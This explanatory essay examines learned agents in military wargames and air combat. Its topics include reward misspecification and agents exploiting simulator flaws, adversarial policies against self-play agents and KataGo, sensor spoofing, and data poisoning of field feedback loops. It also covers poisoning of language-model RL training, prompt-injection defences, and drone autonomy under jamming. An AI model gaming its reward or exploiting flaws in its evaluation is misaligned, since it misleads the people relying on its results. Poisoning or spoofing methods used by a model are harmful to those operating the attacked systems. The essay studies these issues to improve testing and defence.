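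The team tested a way to encourage originality in a separate scenario, the defence of a stretch of coast. A second network predicted what would happen after each action, and the agent earned a "curiosity" reward whenever the prediction was wrong. As the second network improved, familiar situations stopped earning the reward, which pushed the agent towards unfamiliar ones. Agents trained on curiosity alone improved quickly but could not keep winning. Those trained on both curiosity and ordinary rewards won 85% of their campaigns, clearly better than agents trained on either alone. A known weakness of curiosity rewards is that some events remain unpredictable however often an agent sees them. In a simulator that decides combat partly by chance, the agent may earn some of the bonus just for observing random outcomes.

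In both scenarios, only Red was learning. The coastal Blue force followed a fixed plan, and a learning Blue agent is still only an idea for future work. The 91% therefore measures how well Red can defeat a plan that does not react. That can help a Blue planner find weak points, but it is a poor forecast of how a battle would go.

*From Rules to Reasoning*, a 2026 symposium paper by Straford, Reliford and Milligan from Howard University's Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy, proposes that agents investigate strategy for themselves. The agents were tested in a game of capture the flag between two teams of three drones on a 20-by-15 grid. Those with a memory of earlier moves beat rule-based ones, captured more flags and seemed to divide up the work, though the paper gives no figures. The next step would be an outer loop in which the agent proposes a strategy, such as an early rush or a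 guarded flag, tests it over many games and records what carries over to other opponents. The paper presents a design for this loop but does not report running it.

Today an analyst has to infer an agent's strategy from playbacks. If the loop works, the agent would state a hypothesis before testing it, and a person could read and reject it in advance. But the agent would also try far more strategies than anybody could review, and most of the selection would happen before a person saw the results.

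### When the score is not the mission

All these agents maximise a number that a designer chose to represent success. If maximising that number differs from achieving the real aim, the agent still maximises the number, a problem researchers call reward misspecification. This can happen even with an agent that has no malice and isn't very capable, if it practises enough to find the difference.

This could easily happen in the drone game. An agent earns 5 points for each point of damage it inflicts, and a hit does 25 points of damage, so each hit earns 125 points. An agent loses 100 points for hitting a teammate. If the program also counted damage to teammates as damage inflicted, each such hit would earn a net 25 points, and the agents could learn to shoot their teammates even though the designer might well believe the penalty had ruled this out.

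The coastal scenario in Red Force Response gave half a point for each move, 5 points for each attack and a large bonus for winning quickly. A unit that moved on each of 10,800 steps and never attacked would collect 5,400 points, about half the largest possible bonus for a win. Chance and colleagues do not report that any unit did this. They added a penalty for straying too far and cancelled the reward when, for example, a ship tried to sail onto land, because they expected curiosity to draw units towards the boundaries.

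US Army researchers ran into a more direct form of the problem in command-and-control experiments, where the agent exploited flaws in the wargame engine. Such a tactic raises the win rate, but a commander can learn nothing from it about a real enemy.

A surprising tactic can also be a real insight. Protecting the ground station looks like one, because in a real war, too, a force that can see the whole battlefield fights better than one that cannot.

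I would be more suspicious of the aircraft that wait at the edge of missile range.

The air scenario's simulator does not model fuel, so waiting has almost no downside. It also gives each weapon an exact maximum range, whereas a real crew can only estimate a missile's range. Striking all at once may be a sound tactic, but the wait beforehand could be an artefact of the simulator.

PHANG-MAN's head-on attacks raise a different problem, because they may break a rule that nobody encoded. US Air Force training rules restrict head-on gun attacks because of the collision risk. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, an aircraft could lose by taking damage or flying too low, but not by colliding. The Control Zone policy had a penalty for getting too close, but the two shooter policies did not, and their rewards did not depend on which side they attacked from. In a real war, a commander might accept the tactic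 for a drone with nobody on board, but a person should make that decision knowingly.

### Telling a discovery from an artefact

An analyst cannot tell from the win rate which of these is happening. Red won 91% of the 200 test campaigns, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. This is a precise estimate of the agent's performance inside the simulator, but it does not show whether the simulator is accurate.

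An analyst can check a tactic by changing the simulator's settings and running it again. The analyst could make the missiles' range 10% longer, add a fuel limit or delay the radio messages. If Red's win rate fell from 91% to 30% after a small change in range, the tactic would depend on that exact range. Testing both the frozen policy and a newly trained one helps, because a frozen policy that has never had to save fuel may fail for that reason alone, even if the tactic is good. If a new agent trained with a fuel limit arrives at the same tactic, the tactic probably does not depend on unlimited fuel.

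Designers can build some of this variation into training. Straford and colleagues move 15 obstacles and the drones' starting positions before every game, so agents cannot memorise a route. But agents encounter only the variation that designers think to include. Straford and colleagues' game does not model line of sight, so drones can shoot through obstacles, and moving the obstacles would not teach an agent to take cover.

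An analyst can catch errors of this kind by replaying the tactic in a second simulator, written by other people, and looking for the point where the two runs diverge. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both simulators may rest on the same estimates of how far a missile flies. Chance and colleagues had two simulators, a simple one for the air scenario and the more detailed Command: Modern Operations for the coastal one, but they ran each scenario in only one of them, so neither result checks the other.

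Expert reviewers can catch problems that no simulator models, such as a breach of a legal limit or a risk that no commander would accept. Chance and colleagues concede that a real Red commander might refuse some of their agent's gambles, though they think Blue should prepare for them anyway. For PHANG-MAN, a former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks while the team adjusted the rewards. This made the agent fly more sensibly, but the same people helped both to shape its behaviour and to judge it. A reviewer seeing the tactic for the first time is a better check. Experts can still reject a good idea because it looks strange, so they should have to name the assumption they think is false and let someone test it.

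Learned tactics can also be tested against people who adapt. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US Marine Corps scheduled a tournament of this kind for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and contractors play online against an agent from the company Strategy Robot, which uses game theory and adjusts its strategy during the game. The tournament runs on Command Professional Edition, from the same family of software as the British coastal scenario. It should show whether the agent's tactics still work against opponents who are trying to figure them out. It cannot show whether the simulator is accurate, and the players may also exploit flaws in the engine.

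None of these checks is conclusive, so the amount of evidence required should depend on how the result will be used. A planner needs little evidence to consider whether an enemy could use a tactic, but an army needs a great deal before loading that tactic into its drones. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames using language models should not inform planning, doctrine or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Matlin is most concerned about games in which a language model both plays a side and determines what happens, but the standard would suit reinforcement-learning wargames too.

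### Ender's Foundry

In January 2026 the Pentagon made simulation one of its AI priorities. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, a press release from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists seven "pace-setting projects", including a simulation project called Ender's Foundry. The name presumably refers to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy commands a real fleet while believing that the battles are simulated.

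In the official one-sentence description, the project's aim is to speed up AI-enabled simulation, along with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", so that the United States stays ahead of adversaries that use AI. The department does not explain these loops. A natural reading is that developers would use simulation to improve a system and use the system's test results to improve the simulation, and that units in the field would receive tactics from the simulator and send back data on what happened.

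A loop of the second kind could be the best available check on an artefact. If aircraft in an exercise ran short of fuel while waiting at the edge of missile range, developers could add fuel use to the simulator and train the agent again. But they would need reports of failures as well as successes, and somebody would have to work out whether a tactic failed because of the simulator, the crew or the enemy. Data from operations also mostly cover what forces chose to do, so they give little information about tactics that nobody has yet dared to try, where an error in the simulator would matter most.

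The full strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) also requires each project to have a single accountable leader and to demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The first demonstration by intended users was due within six months, by 9 July 2026. No results, budget or demonstration for Ender's Foundry appear to be public. The department has been more open about a sister project, Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported its launch in June.

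Under the memorandum, the department will judge these projects by metrics for deployment speed and cycle time. The memorandum declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. There is a reasonable case for speed, since a tactic that takes two years to approve may be useless by then, and quick feedback from the field can expose a bad model sooner than a long study would. But replaying a tactic in a second simulator or retraining an agent under new assumptions takes time, and a project leader whose monthly report measures speed has a reason to skip these checks. The memorandum sets no comparable measure for how often simulated tactics turn out to be wrong.

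More is public about a related U.S. Air Force project. The service's 2026 briefing slides, *WarMatrix*, describe a wargaming system in which game theory and reinforcement learning generate courses of action, and AFSIM, a physics-based simulator, determines the outcome of every engagement. According to the slides, more than 150 users cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. A later stage on the roadmap is labelled "User vs AI". Air Combat Command, which reported on a wargame that used the system, emphasises that human judgement remains central to planning and adjudication and that users can audit the results.

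The event log should help analysts trace why a plan won. But if an agent both learns its tactics and is tested in AFSIM, the test will not reveal tactics that depend on a flaw in AFSIM. Because WarMatrix is meant to connect several simulators, the Air Force could show commanders only plans that succeed in at least one simulator the agent did not train in.

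## Opponents who exploit learned behaviour

A tactic that works in several accurate simulators can still fail against an enemy who has studied the agent using it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that self-play offers only weak protection against this. An agent that has fought many versions of itself should have met its own worst weaknesses, but it can beat ordinary opponents and still lose to one trained only to find its weak spots.

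### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained to control simulated robots in two-player games. In one game, a humanoid tries to cross a finish line while another tries to stop it. The agents had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps.

The team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward only for winning. Because the runner's policy was fixed, the runner was effectively part of the blocker's environment, which made the attack a standard single-agent learning problem. The attacker could observe the runner's actions but not the numbers inside its network. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

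The ordinary blocker won 47% of its games, while the new one won 86% without standing up. It dropped into a contorted heap, and the runner usually fell without being touched.

To find out why, the team blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but won 99% of its games against the attacker. The runner was therefore falling because it saw the attacker's posture. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

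The attack worked better in some cases than in others. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, a smaller share than ordinary opponents won.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents mostly solved that problem. But new attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. They had to win differently, by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

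### The attacks on KataGo

Those robots were not especially good at their games, so a much stronger agent might have had no such gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

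Their attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The first attacker learned to make KataGo, playing without search, pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Once KataGo had a handwritten rule about when to pass, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

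The team then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

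The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. An amateur can therefore beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats every professional.

The attacker's success depended partly on playing millions of practice games against an exact copy of its target, which a real enemy may rarely get to do. Against two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But once somebody understands a weakness, they can explain it to others. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, learned the trick and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without any computer help. An enemy may also find a copy of a drone's policy in a captured drone. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes another route, in which an attacker imitates a drone's policy from the position and speed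 it broadcasts to nearby aircraft. Even if a military drone stops broadcasting, the enemy can still watch it fly.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which eventually lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against them at 4,096 visits.

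Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In their second repair, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. An attacker trained for the purpose beat every version:

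| Version of the Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program almost always beat the attackers it had already faced. A new attacker won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the program's training compute, and nearly all the successful attacks were new variations on the ring, which people find easy to spot. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

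Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Two copies of the same program seldom build large rings against each other, so neither learns to judge them.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a better result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, where a network that mixes the two designs cut the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and did not test their network against a new attacker trained to beat it, a test the other repairs failed. The KataGo project began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and they are its strongest yet. Its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure how the new ones would do against a trained attacker.

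### Why a high average does not limit the worst case

Imagine a policy that wins every game except those that reach one particular position, from which it always loses. Against randomly chosen opponents, that position comes up in one game out of 100, so the policy's average win rate is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 99%.

A tester who plays 1,000 such games will see about 990 wins and can be confident that the true average is between roughly 98.2% and 99.5%. That estimate is correct for opponents who aren't trying to reach the position, but an opponent who knows the position and can always reach it will win every game. In general, the policy wins a fraction 1 − *q* of its games, where *q* is the chance of reaching the position. If an opponent can reach it only 60% of the time, the policy wins 40%.

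A rarer weakness is even easier to miss. If the position comes up once in 100,000 random games, a tester who plays 1,000 games has a 99% chance of never seeing it and reporting a perfect record, even though the opponent who exploits it still wins every time.

The 91% win rate of the British wargaming agent Red Force Response is an average against a Blue force with a fixed plan. Training an attacker against a policy instead tests how easily the policy can be exploited. If the attacker wins 86% of its games, the policy is at least that easy to exploit. If the attacker fails, the policy may be robust, or the attacker may have missed a weakness. Tseng and colleagues think some of their intermediate versions looked robust only because the attackers had got stuck during training.

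### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often include attackers in training, but this can lower performance when there is no attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with robust training, in which an attacker slightly distorts what a simulated robot senses. A four-legged robot with ordinary training scored 5,381 without an attack and −3,107 under the worst attack. With robust training, it scored 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 under the worst attack. Across four robots, robust training reduced the score without an attack by 32% to 72%.

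Li and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce performance when there is no attack. If the distortions are too small to change which action is best, the best policy is in theory also the most robust. In practice, training against a very strong attacker tends to get stuck on cautious, mediocre policies that no small change improves. They therefore adjust the attacker's strength during training, which gave better scores than plain robust training both with and without an attack.

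*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in a fighting game, training against a varied population of opponents also generally made policies harder to exploit than training in the single-player game did. But a newly trained attacker still eventually beat every policy more than half the time, and human players beat the policies fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

A simpler approach is to filter the agent's observations before they reach the policy. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attack and defence in a simulated moon landing and simulated motorway driving. Some filters did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last few observations worked consistently well, but the attacks target the policy and do not adapt to the filter, so the results may overstate its effectiveness against an opponent who knows about the filter.

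Defences that work against a known attack have often failed when the attack changed. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a defence that worked in StarCraft II against a single attacker the defender knew about in advance, but failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them. Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of them over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for the majority.

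Testing is improving, however. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) evaluates each finished policy against an attacker trained against a frozen copy of it, as Gleave and colleagues did, and reports better results than earlier methods on four simulated control tasks. Robust training can make an attack weaker or harder to carry out, but no method yet protects an agent against attackers in general.

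### Deceiving the sensors

A military opponent can target what the agent senses, the data it learns from, or the link to its supervisor. The opponent does not need access to the agent's software to deceive its sensors. The fallen robot changed only its own posture, which the runner observed accurately. An enemy can also put out dummy vehicles or transmit false satellite navigation signals.

Defenders cross-check sensors. A drone can compare its satellite position with its camera and motion sensors, and reject a reading that implies it moved impossibly fast. It is difficult to choose how much disagreement to tolerate. If a check accepts an error that grows by half a metre per second, an attacker who stays just below that limit can shift the drone's estimated position by nearly 300 metres in ten minutes. A stricter limit will reject genuine readings during hard turns or in bad weather. Extra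 sensors also add weight and use power.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents revised both the attacks on a humanoid robot and the defences against them. The defenders first checked the order of messages and whether reported positions were plausible, then added limits on accumulated drift. The attackers responded by changing the reported progress slowly enough to stay under the speed limit.

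Without defences, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the robot's mission. With defences running, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 trials against those disruptive attacks. In another 30 trials, the defended robot faced attacks that had been harmless without defences, yet it reached its goal in only 14. The defences caused no failures when there was no attack, so an attacker can apparently use a safety check to disrupt the robot it is meant to protect.

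### Poisoning the data

An opponent can also plant examples in the data an agent learns from. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) shows how this works when several parties jointly train a language model by reinforcement learning. The reward depends mainly on whether an answer is correct and in the right format. A malicious participant submits correct answers that also contain unwanted material. Because one score applies to the whole text, training reinforces the unwanted material along with the correct answer.

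In a military setting, an opponent could exploit the loop that sends field data back to developers. The Pentagon's Ender's Foundry project may include such a loop. If an army retrains its drones on what they recorded last month, the enemy can influence the next policy the drones learn by choosing what to show them.

The usual defence is data provenance, a record of where each item came from and who has handled it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a recording since the drone made it, but an opponent may have staged the scene, so somebody also has to look for staged events and compare the policy before and after retraining. These checks slow updates, and strict provenance rules will exclude useful recordings from allies or captured equipment.

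Language-model agents face a related problem when they read hostile text during a mission. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated attacker rewrites such text until it gets past the defence. The defences that held up best restricted which sources could supply the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious wording. An agent restricted in this way cannot act on a useful report from a source that nobody approved beforehand.

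### Attacking the link

An enemy can forge a supervisor's commands or block them. Authentication guards against forgery by having the operator's station use a secret key to compute a short code from each command, which the drone checks before it obeys. A counter in each message lets the drone reject a genuine command that the enemy has recorded and sent again. Authentication could have defeated the forged disconnect command that a Ukrainian unit used against Russian drones.

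Authentication can also fail, because units have to distribute keys and replace them when the enemy captures a drone. A drone with the wrong key will reject its own operator's commands. The Patriot battery had a similar problem in 2003, when it lacked the codes for an identification mode that every coalition aircraft used.

No code helps when jamming prevents the message from arriving. Designers therefore give the drone a preset behaviour for a lost link, and the main options are to return home, hold or continue the mission:

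| Preset | Advantage | Cost against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | The drone takes no further unsupervised action and may survive | A jammer can end the mission at will, and the enemy may follow the drone to its base |
| Hold position | The link has time to recover | The drone burns fuel and is an easy target |
| Continue | Jamming does not stop the mission | Nobody can correct a mistake or call off an attack |

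Returning home also requires the drone to know where it is, which is hard if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too.

Designers can choose different presets for different functions. The drones at the river crossing could keep watching during a loss of contact but stop passing targets to the artillery. That would prevent an unsupervised strike, but the enemy could then use a jammer to protect its crossing from artillery fire. What a person approved before the link failed also matters. A drone that looks for a new target is deciding for itself what to attack, whereas one that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator selected five seconds earlier is carrying out a recent human decision, although the operator can no longer cancel it.

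### How jamming pushes forces towards autonomy

Returning a jammed one-way attack drone home saves little, and having it hold wastes its battery, so there is strong pressure to let it continue. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming by shifting more of the drones' work to onboard systems.

Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) that people still flew Ukraine's drones manually towards the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. Valle thought full autonomy was perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. Two months later, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment described growing use of drones that can complete a mission after jamming cuts off the operator (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

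Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes long-range Russian drones that navigate using stored pictures of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. This alone need not reduce human control, since an operator could still be linked to the drone.

Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, reports that a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, struck a Ukrainian facility. The wreck contained a camera and a computer but not the usual control antenna, so the drone may have attacked without a person steering it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, expects navigation, target selection and attack all to become autonomous. The wreck does not establish that much autonomy, because a person may have programmed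 the target before launch.

Deceiving a drone's sensors becomes more attractive as jamming becomes less effective. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as a way to mislead AI guidance. An operator with a working video link might notice that the target is a dummy or an ambulance and abort. A drone with no link depends on its recognition software, and the enemy can keep changing the dummies until they fool it.

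## Automatic safety limits on trained pilots, from simulator to aircraft

When jamming cuts the link to the operator, only a person or system on board can supervise the agent flying the aircraft. The first learned agents to fly a real fighter had a pilot on board who could disconnect them with a switch. A combat drone has nobody on board, so software has to do at least part of that pilot's job. Engineers already know how to automate the part of the job that keeps altitude, position and airframe stress within limits, and they can prove that their method works as long as their model of the aircraft is accurate.

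### From a simulated F-16 to a real one

The AlphaDogfight Trials were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. The programme's test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first agent flights, in early December 2022 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Agents from four teams flew the X-62A over several days, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA skipped a planned stage of practice on a smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

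Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which DARPA did not list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that, before the flights, engineers added a rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, which the simulator had lacked. The agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but some of those wins may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real F-16.

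In autumn 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against ordinary F-16s flown by human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as seems likely, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. A safety pilot who waited until then to reach for the switch would probably have been too late, so the pilots had to judge much earlier in each pass whether the agent would keep its distance.

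They never used the switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said that they had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. This record is good but short. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 21 flights took place before the dogfights, so the true total may be higher. On Kohler's count, the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, and no single version flew 21 times. Even 21 flights of one version without a takeover would show, with 95% confidence, only that pilots would need to take over in fewer than about 13% of flights.

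Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified, so the public evidence that learned agents can beat skilled pilots still comes from simulators. Winning was not the team's main aim, however. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called dogfighting "the problem to solve" so that the school could start testing such agents in the air. For that purpose, the fact that the switch was not used matters more than who won.

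The safety pilots were also better placed to supervise the agents than the pilots who might eventually work with them, because watching the agent was a large part of their job. ACE's longer-term idea is for the agent to fight at close range while the human pilot manages the wider battle, which leaves the pilot less attention for supervision. DARPA's researchers have studied how far pilots trust an agent in this arrangement by recording their physical responses in two-seat L-29 training jets.

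### Air-combat autonomy by late 2026

By May 2024, the Air Force was confident enough to let an agent fly its most senior civilian, Secretary Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In autumn 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI systems as routine.

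In April 2026, agents on the X-62 used live data from an infrared sensor pod to find and intercept airborne targets, whereas the AlphaDogfight simulator had supplied exact positions. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. Intercepting an aircraft is easier than outmanoeuvring one that fights back, but the agent must cope with imperfect measurements. The X-62 is due to receive a new radar next, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

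DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, in a project called VENOM. Earlier agents needed a unique research aircraft. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can change between human and AI control with a switch. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which should reduce how much engineers have to retest.

These F-16s will help DARPA develop agents for combat beyond visual range, where several aircraft on each side find one another by radar and fire missiles from far away. A pilot in such a fight may not know where the enemy is, how many aircraft it has or which signals are genuine. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme until July, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in these conditions and how much people could trust it.

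Uncrewed fighters, which the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are entering production. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force controlled one type, the YFQ-44A, from an F-22 in flight. A second type, the YFQ-42A, fired its first air-to-air missile in late November 2026, nearly six months after the YFQ-44A did, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) notes that the target was digital. Earlier flights with inert weapons had checked, among other things, that the drone carried out its operator's commands precisely. These tests provide useful evidence about weapons and command links, but little about how a learned policy would behave in a fight with the link down.

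### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the pilot, human or software, and the aircraft's controls. It passes commands through almost unchanged while the aircraft is well inside its limits and alters them when the aircraft approaches those limits. F-16s already carry a simple version, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that predicts the flight path and, if the path leads into the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the system with saving a number of lives.

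*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual filter called Guardrails. To use it, an engineer must supply a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, a safety function and a backup manoeuvre.

The aircraft's state *x* is a list of measured quantities such as position, altitude and roll angle. The safety function *h*(*x*) turns this list into a single number, which is at least zero whenever the aircraft is within its limits. For an altitude floor, *h*(*x*) is the altitude minus the height of the floor. If there are several limits, the engineer writes a function for each and uses the smallest value, so breaking any one limit makes *h*(*x*) negative.

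Checking *h*(*x*) from moment to moment is not enough, because an aircraft in a steep dive one metre above its altitude floor still has a positive *h*(*x*), even though nothing can keep it above the floor. The filter therefore also needs a backup manoeuvre that leads to safety, such as a hard pull-up for an altitude floor. On the X-62, the backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary on the map without changing its altitude.

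The filter repeatedly forecasts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. Let φ(θ, *x*) be the forecast state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre, and let *T* be the length of the forecast. The safety margin is

*m*(*x*) = min { lowest value of *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T*,  *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)) }

The first term is at least zero if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre. The second term uses another function, *h*_b, which is at least zero if the aircraft would end the manoeuvre in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely.

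The safe region is the set of states with a margin of at least zero. An aircraft that starts inside this region can always stay there by flying the backup manoeuvre. After it flies the first second, the forecast has already covered the rest.

The filter then blends the desired command with the backup command:

*u* = (1 − λ) *u*_desired + λ *u*_backup,  where λ = e^(−β max(0, *m*(*x*)))

The blend factor λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is zero. The constant β determines how early the filter begins to act. If β is 0.02 per metre, the backup's weight is about 2% at a margin of 200 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 100% at zero. Suppose that at 50 metres a learned policy commands 10 m/s² of downward acceleration, while the backup commands 30 m/s² upwards. The blended command is 0.63 × (−10) + 0.37 × 30, or about 5 m/s² upwards.

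Engineers have other ways to combine the two commands. A switching filter leaves the desired command alone until the last safe moment and then replaces it completely, which can be abrupt. An optimising filter interferes as little as possible at each step by searching for the safe command closest to the desired one, but it needs more computing. Blending is smooth and needs little computing, though it may change a command more than safety requires.

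The mathematical guarantee holds regardless of who or what supplies the desired command, provided that the command does not jump in response to tiny changes in the aircraft's state. This makes the method attractive for learned policies, because engineers can prove that the aircraft will stay above its floor without understanding the numbers inside the network.

### An altitude floor in numbers

Take an aircraft that is descending at 100 m/s and can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 30 m/s². Before it levels off, it loses

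*v*² / 2*a* = 100² / (2 × 30) ≈ 167 metres.

A person who takes one second to react lets the aircraft fall another 100 metres before the pull-up starts. An automatic monitor that checks every 0.02 seconds adds at most 2 metres to the fall. If the aircraft is at 1,200 metres and the floor is 1,000, the monitor can still level it off at about 1,031 metres. The person would level it off at about 933 metres, 67 metres below the floor.

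Reacting within one second is also fast for a person. The remote operator in the river-crossing example needed 15 seconds, and this aircraft would fall 1,500 metres in that time. An automatic layer is therefore better than a human veto for limits of this kind.

However, the calculation is accurate only if it reflects how the aircraft actually responds. Controls take time to act, and if the upward acceleration builds up with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, the aircraft loses about 29 metres more height. If a heavy load of weapons cuts the available acceleration to 20 m/s², the height loss rises from 167 to 250 metres, and a filter still set to 30 m/s² will start the pull-up 83 metres too low.

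An opponent can attack the measurements too. The filter compares the aircraft's estimated position with the boundary it has to enforce, so a forged satellite signal that shifts the estimate by 300 metres also shifts the enforced boundary by 300 metres, without any fault in the filter. The opponent may also work out where the limits are. An opposing pilot who knows that a drone will not go below a certain altitude can escape by diving below it, or can force the drone down to that altitude, where it has fewer ways to turn. Operators can make the limits harder to learn by changing them between missions, but they cannot remove the problem without giving up limits that are worth having.

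### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues tested the Guardrails filter on the X-62 between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. In these tests it supervised a human pilot, not a learned agent, although the X-62 can fly with either. The researchers believe this was the first use of this type of mathematical safety control on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

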